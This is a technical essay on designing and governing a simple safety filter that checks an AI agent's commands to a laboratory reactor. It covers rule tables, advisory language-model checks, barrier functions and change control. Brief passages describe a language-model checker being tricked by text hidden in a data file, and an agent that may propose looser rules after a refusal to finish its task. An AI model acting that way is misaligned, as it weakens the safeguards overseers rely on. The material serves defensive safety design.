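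Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides about the 2001 paper, notes that chemical process control usually lacks a precise model of the plant, so engineers may have to find the recoverable range by experiment. The slides also give Sha's model of reliability:

*R*(*t*) = e^(−*kCt*/*E*)

Here *R*(*t*) is the probability that the software runs for time *t* without failing, *C* is its complexity, *E* is the effort spent developing it, and *k* is a constant. Doubling the complexity with the same effort squares the reliability, so 90% falls to 81%. Sha chose the formula because it fits three plausible assumptions (complexity adds bugs, extra effort removes fewer and fewer of them, and budgets are finite), not because measurements established it.

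The model can also help a laboratory decide whether to write three filters and take a majority vote. If three teams share the effort that would have made one filter 90% reliable, each filter is only 73% reliable, and the majority is right 82% of the time. Voting is more reliable than a single filter only if the single filter would already be more than about 95% reliable and the three filters make independent mistakes. Three people working from the same hazard table would all leave out whatever the table leaves out.

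Diversity helps more when the parts are of different kinds. *GURU* (2026), which describes AI agents for engineering and operations, reports that the main concern about shared failures in nuclear plants' digital controls is a software fault present in every identical copy. The reactor's cut-out is a relay, so a bug in the filter's code cannot disable it. But *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, a 2026 paper on the same kind of architecture, warns that separating the safety part does not make it independent. Someone still has to check for shared sensors, power supplies, processors and timing. If the agent and the filter run on one computer, an agent that uses up the memory could delay a verdict, so a small separate computer for the filter is worth buying.

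### Counting the cases

The number of lines is only a rough guide to how hard a filter is to review. Sha measures logical complexity by the number of states that someone has to check. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give over a billion.

| Conditions | Combinations if all can interact | Time at one minute each | Cases if each rule uses only two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
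| 10 | 1,024 | 17 hours | 20 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 years | 40 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 2,043 years | 60 |

A computer could run a billion cases in a night, but a chemist has to supply the right verdicts.

The numbers in the last column are so much smaller because a reviewer can check independent rules one at a time. This works if the filter passes a command only when it satisfies every rule that applies, so that no rule can lift another's block. The reactor's seven rules use eight conditions, one for each rule except the keep-stirring rule, which has two: whether the requested speed is below 200 rpm, and whether a dose is running or ended less than 30 minutes ago. The eight conditions have 256 combinations, but checking each rule separately takes only 16 cases. If every condition can also be "unknown" because a reading is missing, there are 6,561 combinations but only 27 cases to check separately.

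Exceptions reduce this advantage. Suppose the laboratory allows dosing faster than 5 mL/min if the vessel holds at least 600 mL, the contents are below 70 °C and the stirrer runs at 300 rpm or more. The rate rule alone now has four conditions and 16 cases, as many as the whole rule set had before. Checking rules separately also cannot reveal conflicts between them, so the laboratory still needs the solver or table described earlier to find those.

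The number of possible command sequences grows even faster. Wang and colleagues calculate that their robot's 11 types of action allow 1.38 × 10¹⁰⁴ sequences of 100 steps, before counting amounts and positions. A filter doesn't need to list these sequences if it checks each command against the current state, provided that the state includes all the relevant history. For example, the keep-stirring rule needs the time since the last dose. A rule that directly limited unreacted reagent would need a running estimate of how much remains, which is much harder to review.

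### Rules as a table

The standards for industrial safety systems also restrict the programming language. IEC 61511, which covers automatic shutdown systems in the process industry, distinguishes three kinds of language. A fixed language lets the user set only a few parameters. A limited variability language lets the user combine ready-made functions from a library. *Limited variability language (LVL)*, by the safety consultancy exida, gives the example of ladder diagrams, which look like relay wiring. A full variability language, such as C or Python, can express almost any program. In *The Dos and Don'ts of SIS Application Programming*, exida advises using only fixed and limited variability languages for shutdown systems. Any part written in a full variability language must also meet the software requirements of IEC 61508, the parent standard.

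Control Design's *Which IEC 61131-3 languages are best for programmable safety controllers?* adds that many safety controllers restrict outside libraries and complex algorithms that nobody can fully verify. A laboratory filter written in Python usually has no such restriction, so a colleague can import a library into a rule, and the reviewer then has to trust the library too.

A laboratory can get much of the same benefit by keeping the rules in a typed table, where each column accepts only certain kinds of entry, and having one short program apply every row. The reactor's rules fit into seven rows.

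| Command | Value to check | Must be | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the jacket temperature | Requested set point | At most | 80 °C |
| Start dosing | Requested rate | At most | 5 mL/min |
| Start dosing | Stirrer speed | At least | 200 rpm |
| Start dosing | Volume after the dose | At most | 800 mL |
| Start dosing | Contents temperature | At least | 60 °C |
| Start dosing | Volume before the dose | At least | 300 mL |
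| Set the stirrer speed, during a dose or within 30 minutes of its end | Requested speed | At least | 200 rpm |

For every row, the program also blocks the command if the value is missing. The types prevent some of the earlier errors. A rate must include its unit, so the program can convert millilitres per second or reject the entry, and a dose volume must be greater than zero, which rules out the dose of −200 mL. Types cannot detect a wrong number, but a chemist who cannot program can spot one by reading the table.

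The program itself needs review only once and should rarely change. It can also be short, since it only has to find the rows for a command, fetch the values, compare them and return the verdict. Yang and colleagues' translated rules have a similar form, but their library has 15 constraint types, which is much more to read than "at most" and "at least".

### What short rules leave out

Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, distinguish the complexity of a program from the complexity of the problem it solves. They define a problem's complexity as that of its simplest version that is still complete and accurate. A filter simpler than its problem must therefore leave something out, so it can miss hazards or avoid them by refusing more than necessary.

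Interactions between devices make it harder to keep the filter simple. Suppose the laboratory buys a second identical reactor and connects it to the same thermostat, which can remove 100 watts. A dose at 5 mL/min releases 67 watts, so either reactor can dose safely alone. If both dose at once, they release 133 watts. Every command satisfies all seven rules, yet the contents of both vessels get about 20 °C hotter in roughly 25 minutes, until the cut-outs stop the pumps. One extra rule that lets only one reactor dose at a time would prevent this, but it would also block two simultaneous doses at 3 mL/min, which together release only 80 watts. To allow those, the filter would have to add up the heat from every reactor and compare it with what the thermostat can remove, and someone would have to keep both figures accurate.

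A short rule can also depend on a complicated estimate. Wang and colleagues' system builds its record of the laboratory starting from a camera image. A vision-language model, a neural network that interprets pictures and text, identifies the objects, and other software locates them. The rule "pour only into an empty beaker" takes one line, but a reviewer who checked only that line would have checked almost none of what determines whether the filter allows a pour. By Anderson's standard, the software that classifies the beaker as empty is part of the filter. Weighing the beaker would give the rule a simpler basis, since an empty beaker has a known weight.

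### What Safe-SDL adds

*Safe-SDL* puts much more into the filter. Its central component, a "safety kernel", makes the final decision on each command. The kernel uses a digital twin, a simulation of the laboratory kept up to date with sensor data, and handles each command as a transaction with six stages. The table shows what the stages could do for a dose on the reactor.

| Stage | What happens | Problem it addresses |
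|---|---|---|
| Create | The agent files a request, and the software logs it with the agent's reasoning | A near miss that nobody can reconstruct |
| Read | The software locks the pump and records the sensor readings | A second dose that starts during the first |
| Undergo | The digital twin simulates the whole dose | Permitted steps that are dangerous together |
| Test | The software compares the simulated run with the limits | A limit crossed only halfway through |
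| Do | The pump runs, and the software aborts if the readings stray from the prediction | Cooling that fails during the dose |
| Confirm | The software checks the result and unlocks the pump | A pump that delivers the wrong volume |

The model for this is a database transaction, which either finishes or leaves the records as they were. The comparison is limited because software cannot take reacted reagent back out of a vessel the way a database can restore an old record.

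In *Safe-SDL*'s example of these stages, an AI planner proposed adding a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicted a spike to 300 °C, so the kernel rejected the command. The planner then proposed adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passed. The reactor's rate rule would also have slowed the addition, but it does not distinguish reagents that need to be added slowly from those that don't.

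The framework's other main part is the control barrier function, a condition that keeps a system inside a safe region. It uses a quantity *h* that is positive inside the region and zero at its edge, and requires

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

where *γ* sets how quickly the system may approach the edge. If the agent's command would break this condition, the software makes the smallest change that satisfies it. For the reactor, *h* could be 85 °C minus the contents' temperature. With *γ* at 0.1 per minute, the contents may warm by 2 °C per minute at 65 °C, but only by 0.5 °C per minute at 80 °C. The table converts this into dosing rates for 600 mL, using the earlier figures for the reaction's heat.

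| Contents | Fastest warming allowed | Highest rate without cooling | Highest rate if the jacket removes 3.2 kJ per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 °C | 2 °C/min | 3 mL/min | 7 mL/min |
| 75 °C | 1 °C/min | 1.5 mL/min | 5.5 mL/min |
| 80 °C | 0.5 °C/min | 0.75 mL/min | 4.75 mL/min |
| 85 °C | 0 | 0 | 4 mL/min |

The barrier function is more permissive than a fixed limit in some cases. The minimum-volume rule blocked five harmless trial doses of 5 mL into 150 mL. The barrier function would let them start at 0.75 mL/min even without cooling, because it accounts for the smaller volume.

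The drawback is that the filter now depends on the figure for cooling. If the jacket fails while the software still uses 3.2 kJ per minute, a dose at 4 mL/min satisfies the condition all the way to 85 °C, although the contents are warming by 2.7 °C per minute. The cut-out still stops the pump at 85 °C because it needs only a temperature reading. A digital twin has the same weakness on a larger scale because it needs figures for the heat and speed of every reaction. For new reactions, *Safe-SDL* recommends cautious assumptions until someone has measured these values.

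*Safe-SDL* recommends concentrating the critical logic in small, formally verified components, which is consistent with the argument for simplicity, and running the barrier functions on dedicated hardware. It acknowledges that verified parts are typically a small fraction of a system's code, while sensor drivers and communication software rely on ordinary testing. A reviewer would have to trust all of these, plus the twin, before trusting the kernel's verdicts.

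There is little evidence that the whole framework works. The catalyst example is a single timeline. *Safe-SDL* defines a false positive rate but doesn't report one, and it leaves empirical results from deployment to later versions. The benchmark results it cites show that language models make mistakes about laboratory safety, which is a reason to have a filter but doesn't show that this one works.

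### A small core with advisory checks

A laboratory can keep the seven-row table as the core of its filter and add checks that use simulations and language models, as long as these checks can block a command but never lift a block. Wang and colleagues' filter likewise runs a command only if all its layers pass it. One layer checks whether the command is well formed, another whether it fits the progress of the experiment, and another whether it is physically feasible.

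A command must pass both the core and the advisory checks, so bad advice cannot let through anything the core rejects. If text hidden in a data file tricks a language model into approving everything, the laboratory is left with only the core's protection. The reviewer therefore has to read only the core and the few lines that combine the verdicts. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) applies a similar design to changes in cloud computing systems, with a fixed gate that enforces the procedure while the language models' judgement remains probabilistic.

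The extra checks can find errors that a short rule cannot. In the tests of AEGIS, the language models caught script errors that fixed patterns missed, and RABIT's simulator caught one bug that its rules had let through. On the reactors, a simulation could show that two doses would overload the shared thermostat.

The argument holds only under certain conditions, which the laboratory has to build in:

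- Advisory checks must not write to the laboratory state that the core reads. Otherwise a language model could "correct" the stirrer speed to 250 rpm and get a dose past the core.
- If an advisory check changes a command, as a barrier function does, the changed command has to go through the core afterwards.
- Commands that make the reactor safer, such as cooling the jacket or stopping the pump, should skip the advisory checks, because blocking them can cause harm.
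- No serious hazard should depend on an advisory check alone. If the only entry beside "wrong reagent in the bottle" is a language model, the laboratory has no dependable safeguard against it.

The main drawback is false rejections, since each check adds its own. Suppose the core wrongly refuses 1% of safe doses and three advisory checks each refuse 5%, all independently. Together they refuse 1 − 0.99 × 0.95³, or about 15%. With ten doses a night, the core alone would interrupt roughly one night in ten, and the full set would interrupt about four in five. Real checks may do worse, judging by AEGIS's false alarms on correct scripts.

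The core has false rejections too. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out that a Simplex system can be only as permissive as its certified safe region allows. Their mobile robots choose a region to suit the current conditions, which took 0.028 milliseconds on average and gave the complex controller more freedom. The reactor equivalent is a temperature limit for each reagent, which would allow fast-reacting ones into a cold vessel. The table would need one more column, and the filter would have to know which reagent is in the bottle.

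Better explanations of refusals can also reduce the drawbacks of a simple filter. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design in which the simple controller passes some information to the complex one, to avoid unnecessary switches to the fallback. A filter does something similar when it returns the reason for a refusal. In Wang and colleagues' acidity tests, the filter stopped an average of 6 proposals per run when the agent had no record of earlier runs and 0.67 when it had one, with the same checks. Each average comes from only three runs and does not show how many of the refusals were false.

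A laboratory that cannot tolerate the interruptions can let an advisory check warn a person during the day and block only at night. The laboratory should also count each check's false rejections separately. If a check rejects too much good work, the staff can switch it off without reviewing the core again, provided they do not rely on it for any hazard in the matrix.

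## Controlling changes to the rules

A review of the reactor's seven-row table is valid only until the laboratory changes. New solvents, replacement pumps and software updates can all change what a rule does, even when its wording stays the same.

### Rules that go out of date

| Change in the laboratory | Unchanged rule | What the rule now allows |
|---|---|---|
| A new solvent that boils at 78 °C | Jacket at most 80 °C | Boiling contents |
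| A smaller stirrer blade | Stirrer at 200 rpm or more | Dosing into poorly mixed contents |
| New thermostat firmware that controls the contents instead of the jacket | Jacket at most 80 °C | A jacket far hotter than 80 °C |
| Wider tubing in the pump, without a new calibration | Rate at most 5 mL/min | Perhaps 9 mL/min |
| A 5-litre vessel | At least 300 mL before dosing | Dosing into a shallow layer that the probe does not reach |

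The thermostat is the least obvious case. Many laboratory thermostats can control the temperature of either the jacket or the contents. If an update switches the default from the jacket to the contents, a thermostat set to 80 °C heats the jacket above 80 °C until the contents reach 80 °C. An update to the pump's software could also cause the unit error described earlier.

None of these changes alters the rule file, so the file's history would not show them. It helps to write next to each rule what it depends on. The note for the jacket rule would list a solvent that boils at 100 °C and a thermostat that controls the jacket. A technician who is about to update the thermostat can then search for "thermostat" and find the rules to recheck.

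Software can also read some limits from the equipment. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that plans and supervises series of experiments, including one on a flow-chemistry robot, which pumps reagents through a reactor lit by lamps. A program called RoBridge connects the agent to the robot and reads the units and bounds from the robot's own software. The lamps accept only five settings, from 0 to 100% in steps of 25, but the robot's software had no way to express this, so the researchers declared the settings by hand. If someone fits lamps with different settings, the list will be wrong until someone edits it.

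### The temporary pipe at Flixborough

The 1974 Flixborough explosion, which made hazard reviews standard, followed a repair. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers, the plant oxidised cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, in a row of six reactors at around 155 °C and 8.6 bar. About two months before the explosion, staff found a crack in the fifth reactor. They removed that reactor and connected the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe to avoid a long shutdown.

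AIChE's *Flixborough Case History* reports that staff calculated that the pipe would withstand the normal working pressure. Nobody considered the bending forces caused by its dog-leg shape. HSE, the British safety regulator, adds that nobody made drawings of the modification or pressure-tested the installed pipework. The acting chief mechanical engineer, who approved the modification, lacked the qualifications for the post, and the post of works manager was vacant. Someone proposed supports for the pipe, but IChemE notes that it rested on a few scaffold poles instead.

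The pipe held for the first few weeks but probably failed on 1 June, when a start-up exposed it to more severe conditions. *Disaster of Chemical Plant at Flixborough* puts the explosion at the equivalent of 15 tonnes of TNT. The official inquiry blamed "a modification which destroyed its integrity", according to The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*. The same article describes a rival theory, in which water mixed with the hot cyclohexane and vaporised. One supporter of that theory suggests that a decision to stop the stirrers contributed, which would also be a change in how the plant ran.

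US law now requires process plants to control such changes. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a rule from the federal workplace safety agency OSHA, has a management-of-change clause, 29 CFR 1910.119(l), that requires written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. Before a change, the employer must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the operating procedures it alters, how long it will last, and who must authorise it. Affected workers must learn about the change before start-up. The clause exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A new pump of the same model would usually qualify, but a pump with different firmware might not.

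The US rule for offshore oil and gas, eCFR's *What criteria for management of change must my SEMS program meet?*, also lists changes of personnel and operating conditions. The vacant manager's post at Flixborough would count as a change of personnel.

IEC 61511 applies the same idea to safety functions such as automatic shutdowns. Before modifying one, a plant must analyse the effect on safety and authorise the work. If the change could affect safety, the engineers return to the earliest design stage affected. A plant may keep running with a safety function bypassed only if a hazard analysis has found that substitute measures reduce the risk enough.

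Research laboratories are mostly exempt from these requirements. OSHA (1992) confirmed in a letter to the American Chemical Society that the process safety rule does not cover laboratories that use small quantities and make no product for sale. For flammable liquids, the rule applies from 10,000 pounds (about 4,500 kg) in one place, and the reactor holds less than a kilogram. IEC 61511 is an industry standard that a university would normally follow only by choice.

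The closest legal counterpart for laboratories is the chemical hygiene plan. According to guidance from Oklahoma DEQ, a state environmental agency, the plan must list the laboratory operations that need prior approval. A laboratory could add "changes to the filter's rules" to that list.

### Raising the jacket limit from 80 to 95 °C

The chemist wants a higher jacket limit because the last few per cent of the reaction is slow. With the jacket at 80 °C, the contents reach about 78 °C and the reaction takes eight hours to finish. If its speed doubles with every 10 °C, it would take about three and a half hours with the contents at 90 °C. Changing the limit in the table takes ten seconds, and 95 °C is still below the solvent's boiling point. But checking only the boiling point would repeat the mistake made at Flixborough, where the pipe was checked only for pressure.

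The chemist instead fills in a form with OSHA's five points.

| Point | Entry |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | Finishing takes 3.5 hours at 90 °C and 8 hours at 78 °C |
| Effect on safety | Contents run closer to boiling; several hazards reopened |
| Procedures | New holding step after each dose; new instructions for the agent |
| Duration | Three months, then a decision to keep or drop it |
| Authorisation | A chemist from another group |

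The next step is to reopen every row of the hazard matrix that relied on the old limit, including the one on the buildup of unreacted reagent. By the earlier heat figures, about 37 mL of this reagent would have to react at once to boil the full vessel from 80 °C, but 9 mL would be enough from 95 °C.

The row on heat building up also changes. The proof for the pump cut-out relied on the contents cooling once the pump stops, because the jacket never exceeds 80 °C. A jacket at 95 °C would keep heating them. Hotter solvent also gives off more vapour, which increases the fire hazard and lowers the level in the vessel overnight. If 120 mL of a recorded 400 mL evaporates, the next dose goes into 280 mL, below the 300 mL that the minimum-volume rule requires. The laboratory therefore fits a condenser, which cools the vapour and returns the liquid to the vessel.

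An independent reviewer then repeats the calculations without seeing the chemist's results. The reviewer needs to understand reaction heat, or their signature would add no more safety than the one at Flixborough. A small group could ask its Chemical Hygiene Officer, whom OSHA's laboratory standard describes as an employee qualified by training or experience to give technical guidance. If the officer is not a reaction chemist, the group should ask one as well.

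### Listing what the new rules allow

A solver can compare the old and new rule sets the way the Cedar tool compares two versions of an access policy. It searches for any command *a* and state *s* such that

old(*s*, *a*) = block and new(*s*, *a*) = pass

The one-number change newly allows every jacket set point above 80 °C and up to 95 °C in every state, including while a dose is running, when the stirrer is stopped, and when the vessel is empty. The chemist had asked only for a holding step after the dose, so the change allows much more than they needed.

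The comparison can also miss commands that become unsafe under the new rules. Suppose the agent sets the jacket to 95 °C, waits, and then starts a dose. The solver does not list that dose as newly allowed, because the old rules would also pass it in that state. The old rules kept the reactor safe by never letting the jacket get that hot. The reviewer therefore also has to find the states that the new rules make reachable and check every other command in them. A model checker can do this automatically.

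The revised proposal replaces the jacket row with three rows.

| Command | Value to check | Must be | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the jacket temperature | Requested set point | At most | 95 °C |
| Set the jacket above 80 °C | Time since the last dose ended | At least | 30 minutes |
| Start dosing | Measured jacket temperature | At most | 80 °C |

The last row uses the measured temperature because the jacket stays hot for a while after the agent lowers the set point. Time since the last dose counts as zero while the pump is running. With these rows, the solver lists only set points above 80 °C that come at least half an hour after a dose.

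The solver should also check the reverse direction and list what the new rules block, because a rule set can pass a safety check by preventing useful work. *MAGS* (2026), which describes a system of agents that attach machine-checked safety proofs to generated programs, gives an extreme example. In one test, all 20 verified control policies passed independent checks for collisions and leaving the permitted area, but none kept its intended function. Adding simple conditions for success raised the number that kept their function to 11, and all 20 still passed the safety checks.

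### The regression suite and the release

The regression suite is the stored tests that the laboratory reruns whenever the rules change. For the reactor, it includes the boundary tests, the replayed accidents and a sample of ordinary runs. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents that write code for robots, describes similar checks for software skills. One system keeps a revision only if it passes a suite of practice tasks, and another rechecks its earlier successes after reorganising its skill library.

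A deliberate change should make some tests fail. Before running the suite, the chemist lists the tests expected to fail, which here are those that require a block at 80.1 and 81 °C. If any other test fails, the change stops until somebody explains why. The reviewer edits the expected verdicts instead of the chemist, because a chemist who made a mistake in the rule could repeat it in the test.

Two more tests fail unexpectedly because the filter blocks the ordinary dose and the dose with every value at its limit, both of which it should allow. Their stored states contain no jacket temperature, since no dosing rule needed one before, and the filter blocks a command when a value is missing. The tests that expect a refused dose still succeed, but each request now breaks two rules, so these tests would succeed even if the stirrer rule were deleted. The reviewer adds a jacket temperature of 70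 °C to every stored dose and writes new tests for 95 and 95.1 °C, for 29 and 31 minutes after a dose, and for dosing with the jacket at 80 and 81 °C.

Shadow mode works well for the new dosing row because that row blocks more than before. It is of little use for testing the looser jacket limit, because the old limit stays in force. The reactor never gets hotter, and an agent that knows the limit seldom requests a higher temperature. An empty shadow log would not show that the looser limit is safe, so the laboratory tests the holding step first with water and then with a small batch, with the chemist present both times.

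The rule table, the tests and the signed form in a release share one version number. The filter records that number with each verdict, so anyone who later replays a run can see which rules applied. Staff install the new version between runs, change the agent's instructions, and check that the filter is running the table the reviewer approved.

Rolling back a rule change can be dangerous. The old rules don't limit the jacket's temperature at the start of a dose, so if the staff restored them while the jacket was at 95 °C, the filter would allow a dose despite the heat. Under the rollback instructions, the staff must therefore cool the jacket to 80 °C before restoring the old rules.

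### Testing the guard code

The program that applies the rules also changes, so it needs its own regression suite. Möller and colleagues' suite for RoBridge covers which requests the robot accepts in each phase of its work, how the form describing the vials is validated, how faults are sorted, and the log. The tests use a mock, which is software that imitates the robot, and a dry run of the real experiment software. RoBridge starts in dry-run mode, and staff must change a setting before it can move any hardware. A small laboratory could copy this arrangement with little work, since the reactor's filter has only three commands to imitate.

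The log makes later tampering visible. Each entry records who did what and when, with a hash (a short code computed from the data) of the robot's state before and after. It also includes a hash of the previous entry, so editing or deleting an entry breaks the chain from there on. The log does not show whether a change was a good one.

Tests on a mock cannot find errors that exist only in the real equipment. The first real run in the robot's campaign failed at the measurement because the agent had requested an acquisition time of 1.64 seconds, and the instrument accepted only 0.4, 0.8, 1.6, 3.2 or 6.4 seconds.

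### When an agent drafts the change

The agent had the acquisition time changed to 1.6 seconds to match the error message. The real fault was that the request had not named a measurement protocol, so the instrument had used its default instead of the fluorine protocol that the chemistry required. An operator noticed this, and the agent added the right protocol but kept 1.6. The operator then told the agent it had overcorrected, because 1.64 was valid with the fluorine protocol. The agent's corrected program had compiled and passed a simulated test, and it took someone who knew the instrument to find the mistake.

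Another of Möller and colleagues' campaigns went better. The optimiser suggested a mixture with 60% ethanol, which the equipment could not prepare from its stock solutions. The agent lowered the upper limit on ethanol to 50% after the operator approved, and carried the 13 valid results into a new campaign. The agent's proposed change was good and easy to check.

A human can also loosen a rule for a poor reason. Late in the robot's campaign, a run failed with an unfamiliar software error, and the agent's program stopped as its rules required. The agent advised inspecting the logs before retrying, but the operator told it to treat the error as another random measurement failure and to retry up to three times, for this run and all later ones. The retry succeeded, but three of the next four measurements gave a yield of exactly zero. The technician later advised discarding everything from the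 first failed run onwards, and the agent excluded seven runs. This rule concerned data quality, so nobody was in danger. A change form would have recorded the operator's reason, that the error was probably random, and a reviewer could have asked for the logs.

These cases support letting an agent propose any change to the safety rules but approve none. The agent should have no permission to write to the rule table or the expected verdicts in the tests. Controlling changes needs care when the rules are easy to edit. Setty and colleagues keep their 22 rules for pipetting scripts in a separate file, so adding a new type of experiment needs no change to the program. Anyone who reviews changes to the program but not to the file would miss the edits that matter most.

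The reviewer should judge the solver's list of newly allowed commands before reading the agent's explanation, which may be persuasive and wrong. Given LabGuard's translation errors, the reviewer should check even a rule that looks like a plain copy of a written sentence. Proposals that follow a refusal need the most care, because a looser rule may be the easiest way for the agent to finish its task. The laboratory should use one agent to draft rules and another to run the experiments.

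An agent could also draft 30 changes in a day, and a chemist who has approved 29 sensible ones will probably read the last one quickly. Limiting the agent to two or three open proposals at a time would force it to put the important ones first.

### Overrides

Some needs cannot wait for a review. Suppose the stirrer's shaft works loose 15 minutes after a dose, and the chemist has to stop it to tighten the fitting. The keep-stirring rule blocks the command for another 15 minutes. An override suspends that rule for a short time, and the filter records it like this:

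| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Suspended rule | Keep-stirring rule, on this reactor only |
| Permitted command | Stop the stirrer, once |
| Owner | The chemist, by name, standing at the reactor |
| Reason | Loose stirrer shaft |
| Substitute measures | Pump unplugged; chemist watches the contents' temperature |
| Period | 14:10 to 14:30 |

At 14:30 the software restores the rule automatically, so no one has to remember to do it. If the stirrer is still stopped then, the filter also has to raise an alarm, because the restored rule checks only new commands and would not restart the motor. The pipe at Flixborough was also called temporary, but calling a change temporary does not ensure that it is removed by a set date.

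The owner must be a person who is present, because an agent may ask for an override but cannot watch the reactor in person or unplug the pump. RoBridge enforces a similar separation for the vials in its robot. A technician has to certify them with a name and PIN at the robot's own computer, not over the network.

RoBridge also has a maintenance hold, which does the opposite of an override. It blocks new work without cancelling anything, and the robot returns to its previous phase when an operator releases the hold. People can use a hold like this freely because a mistaken one only causes a delay. On the reactor, staff should use a hold whenever one is enough and save overrides for cases like the loose shaft.

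Someone should read the override log every month. Three overrides of the same rule for the same reason suggest that the rule is wrong and should be properly changed.

### The Toronto limit and the cost of slow approval

In the Toronto campaign, reported by Liu and colleagues in November 2026, people changed an approved limit outside the approval process. The agent was measuring 28 small reactions on one plate to find which oxidant produced the most dye. It had drafted limits on its own work, including the method, the permitted samples and a maximum of 20 injections into the instrument, and the researcher had approved them.

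About 20 minutes later, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the maximum to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number went directly into the campaign record. Liu and colleagues do not report who made the edit. They call this a limitation of their design, because approved limits could later change outside the approval process.

The injection limit restricted the agent's authority and was not a chemical limit. Each injection used a fraction of a microlitre of a finished sample, so ten more would mainly have used instrument time, about two and a half hours at the 15 minutes per run assumed in the simulations. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough. The agent could not have raised the limit through its own tools, which did not let it approve a campaign or exceed its injection limit.

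Raising a limit on an agent's authority may change how it plans, as well as the cost. When Liu and colleagues replayed the data in simulated campaigns, the agent typically measured the best sample at about its seventh injection. With a budget of 28 injections, enough for every sample, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best one at its 21st. They ran only one campaign at that budget, so the effect is uncertain.

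The same shortcut would matter far more for a chemical limit. If the reactor's jacket limit were stored in a record that staff could edit, someone could raise it to 95 °C during overnight work without a hazard review, solver check or tests. A filter can detect such a change by comparing the hash of its rule table with that of the last approved version, and it can refuse unattended work if they differ.

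With detection alone, the Toronto researcher would have had no permitted way to carry out a reasonable request. The system lacked an "amend" button that would show the old and new values, require the same approval as before, and save a new version. Using it would have taken about a minute.

Long delays in approving rule changes can lead people to bypass the filter. If raising a limit takes three weeks, a chemist with a deadline may start the pump from its front panel, where none of the rules apply. How long a review takes should therefore depend on how much harm the change could cause.

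| Change | Example | Approval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement in kind | The same pump with the same firmware | None; the technician logs it and tests it with water | 10 minutes |
| Tighter limit | Dosing rate from 5 to 4 mL/min | One colleague | 15 minutes |
| Looser limit or new exception | Jacket from 80 to 95 °C | Independent reviewer, with every step above | 4 hours |

Tighter limits still need a colleague's review, because even a harmless-looking one, such as a new minimum jacket temperature of 20 °C, could restrict emergency cooling.

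Suppose the laboratory makes 40 changes a year, of which 12 are replacements in kind, 20 tighten limits and 8 loosen them. Fully reviewing all 40 would take 160 hours. Using the three levels of review would take 39 hours, with 32 spent on the eight changes that loosen limits and so could let a new hazard through.

The laboratory can also check whether people are bypassing the filter. The balance under the reagent bottle shows how much liquid has left, and the filter's log shows how much the filter allowed. If the bottle has lost 90 mL more than the log shows, somebody has probably been using the front panel, and the staff should find out which rule or delay made that seem necessary.
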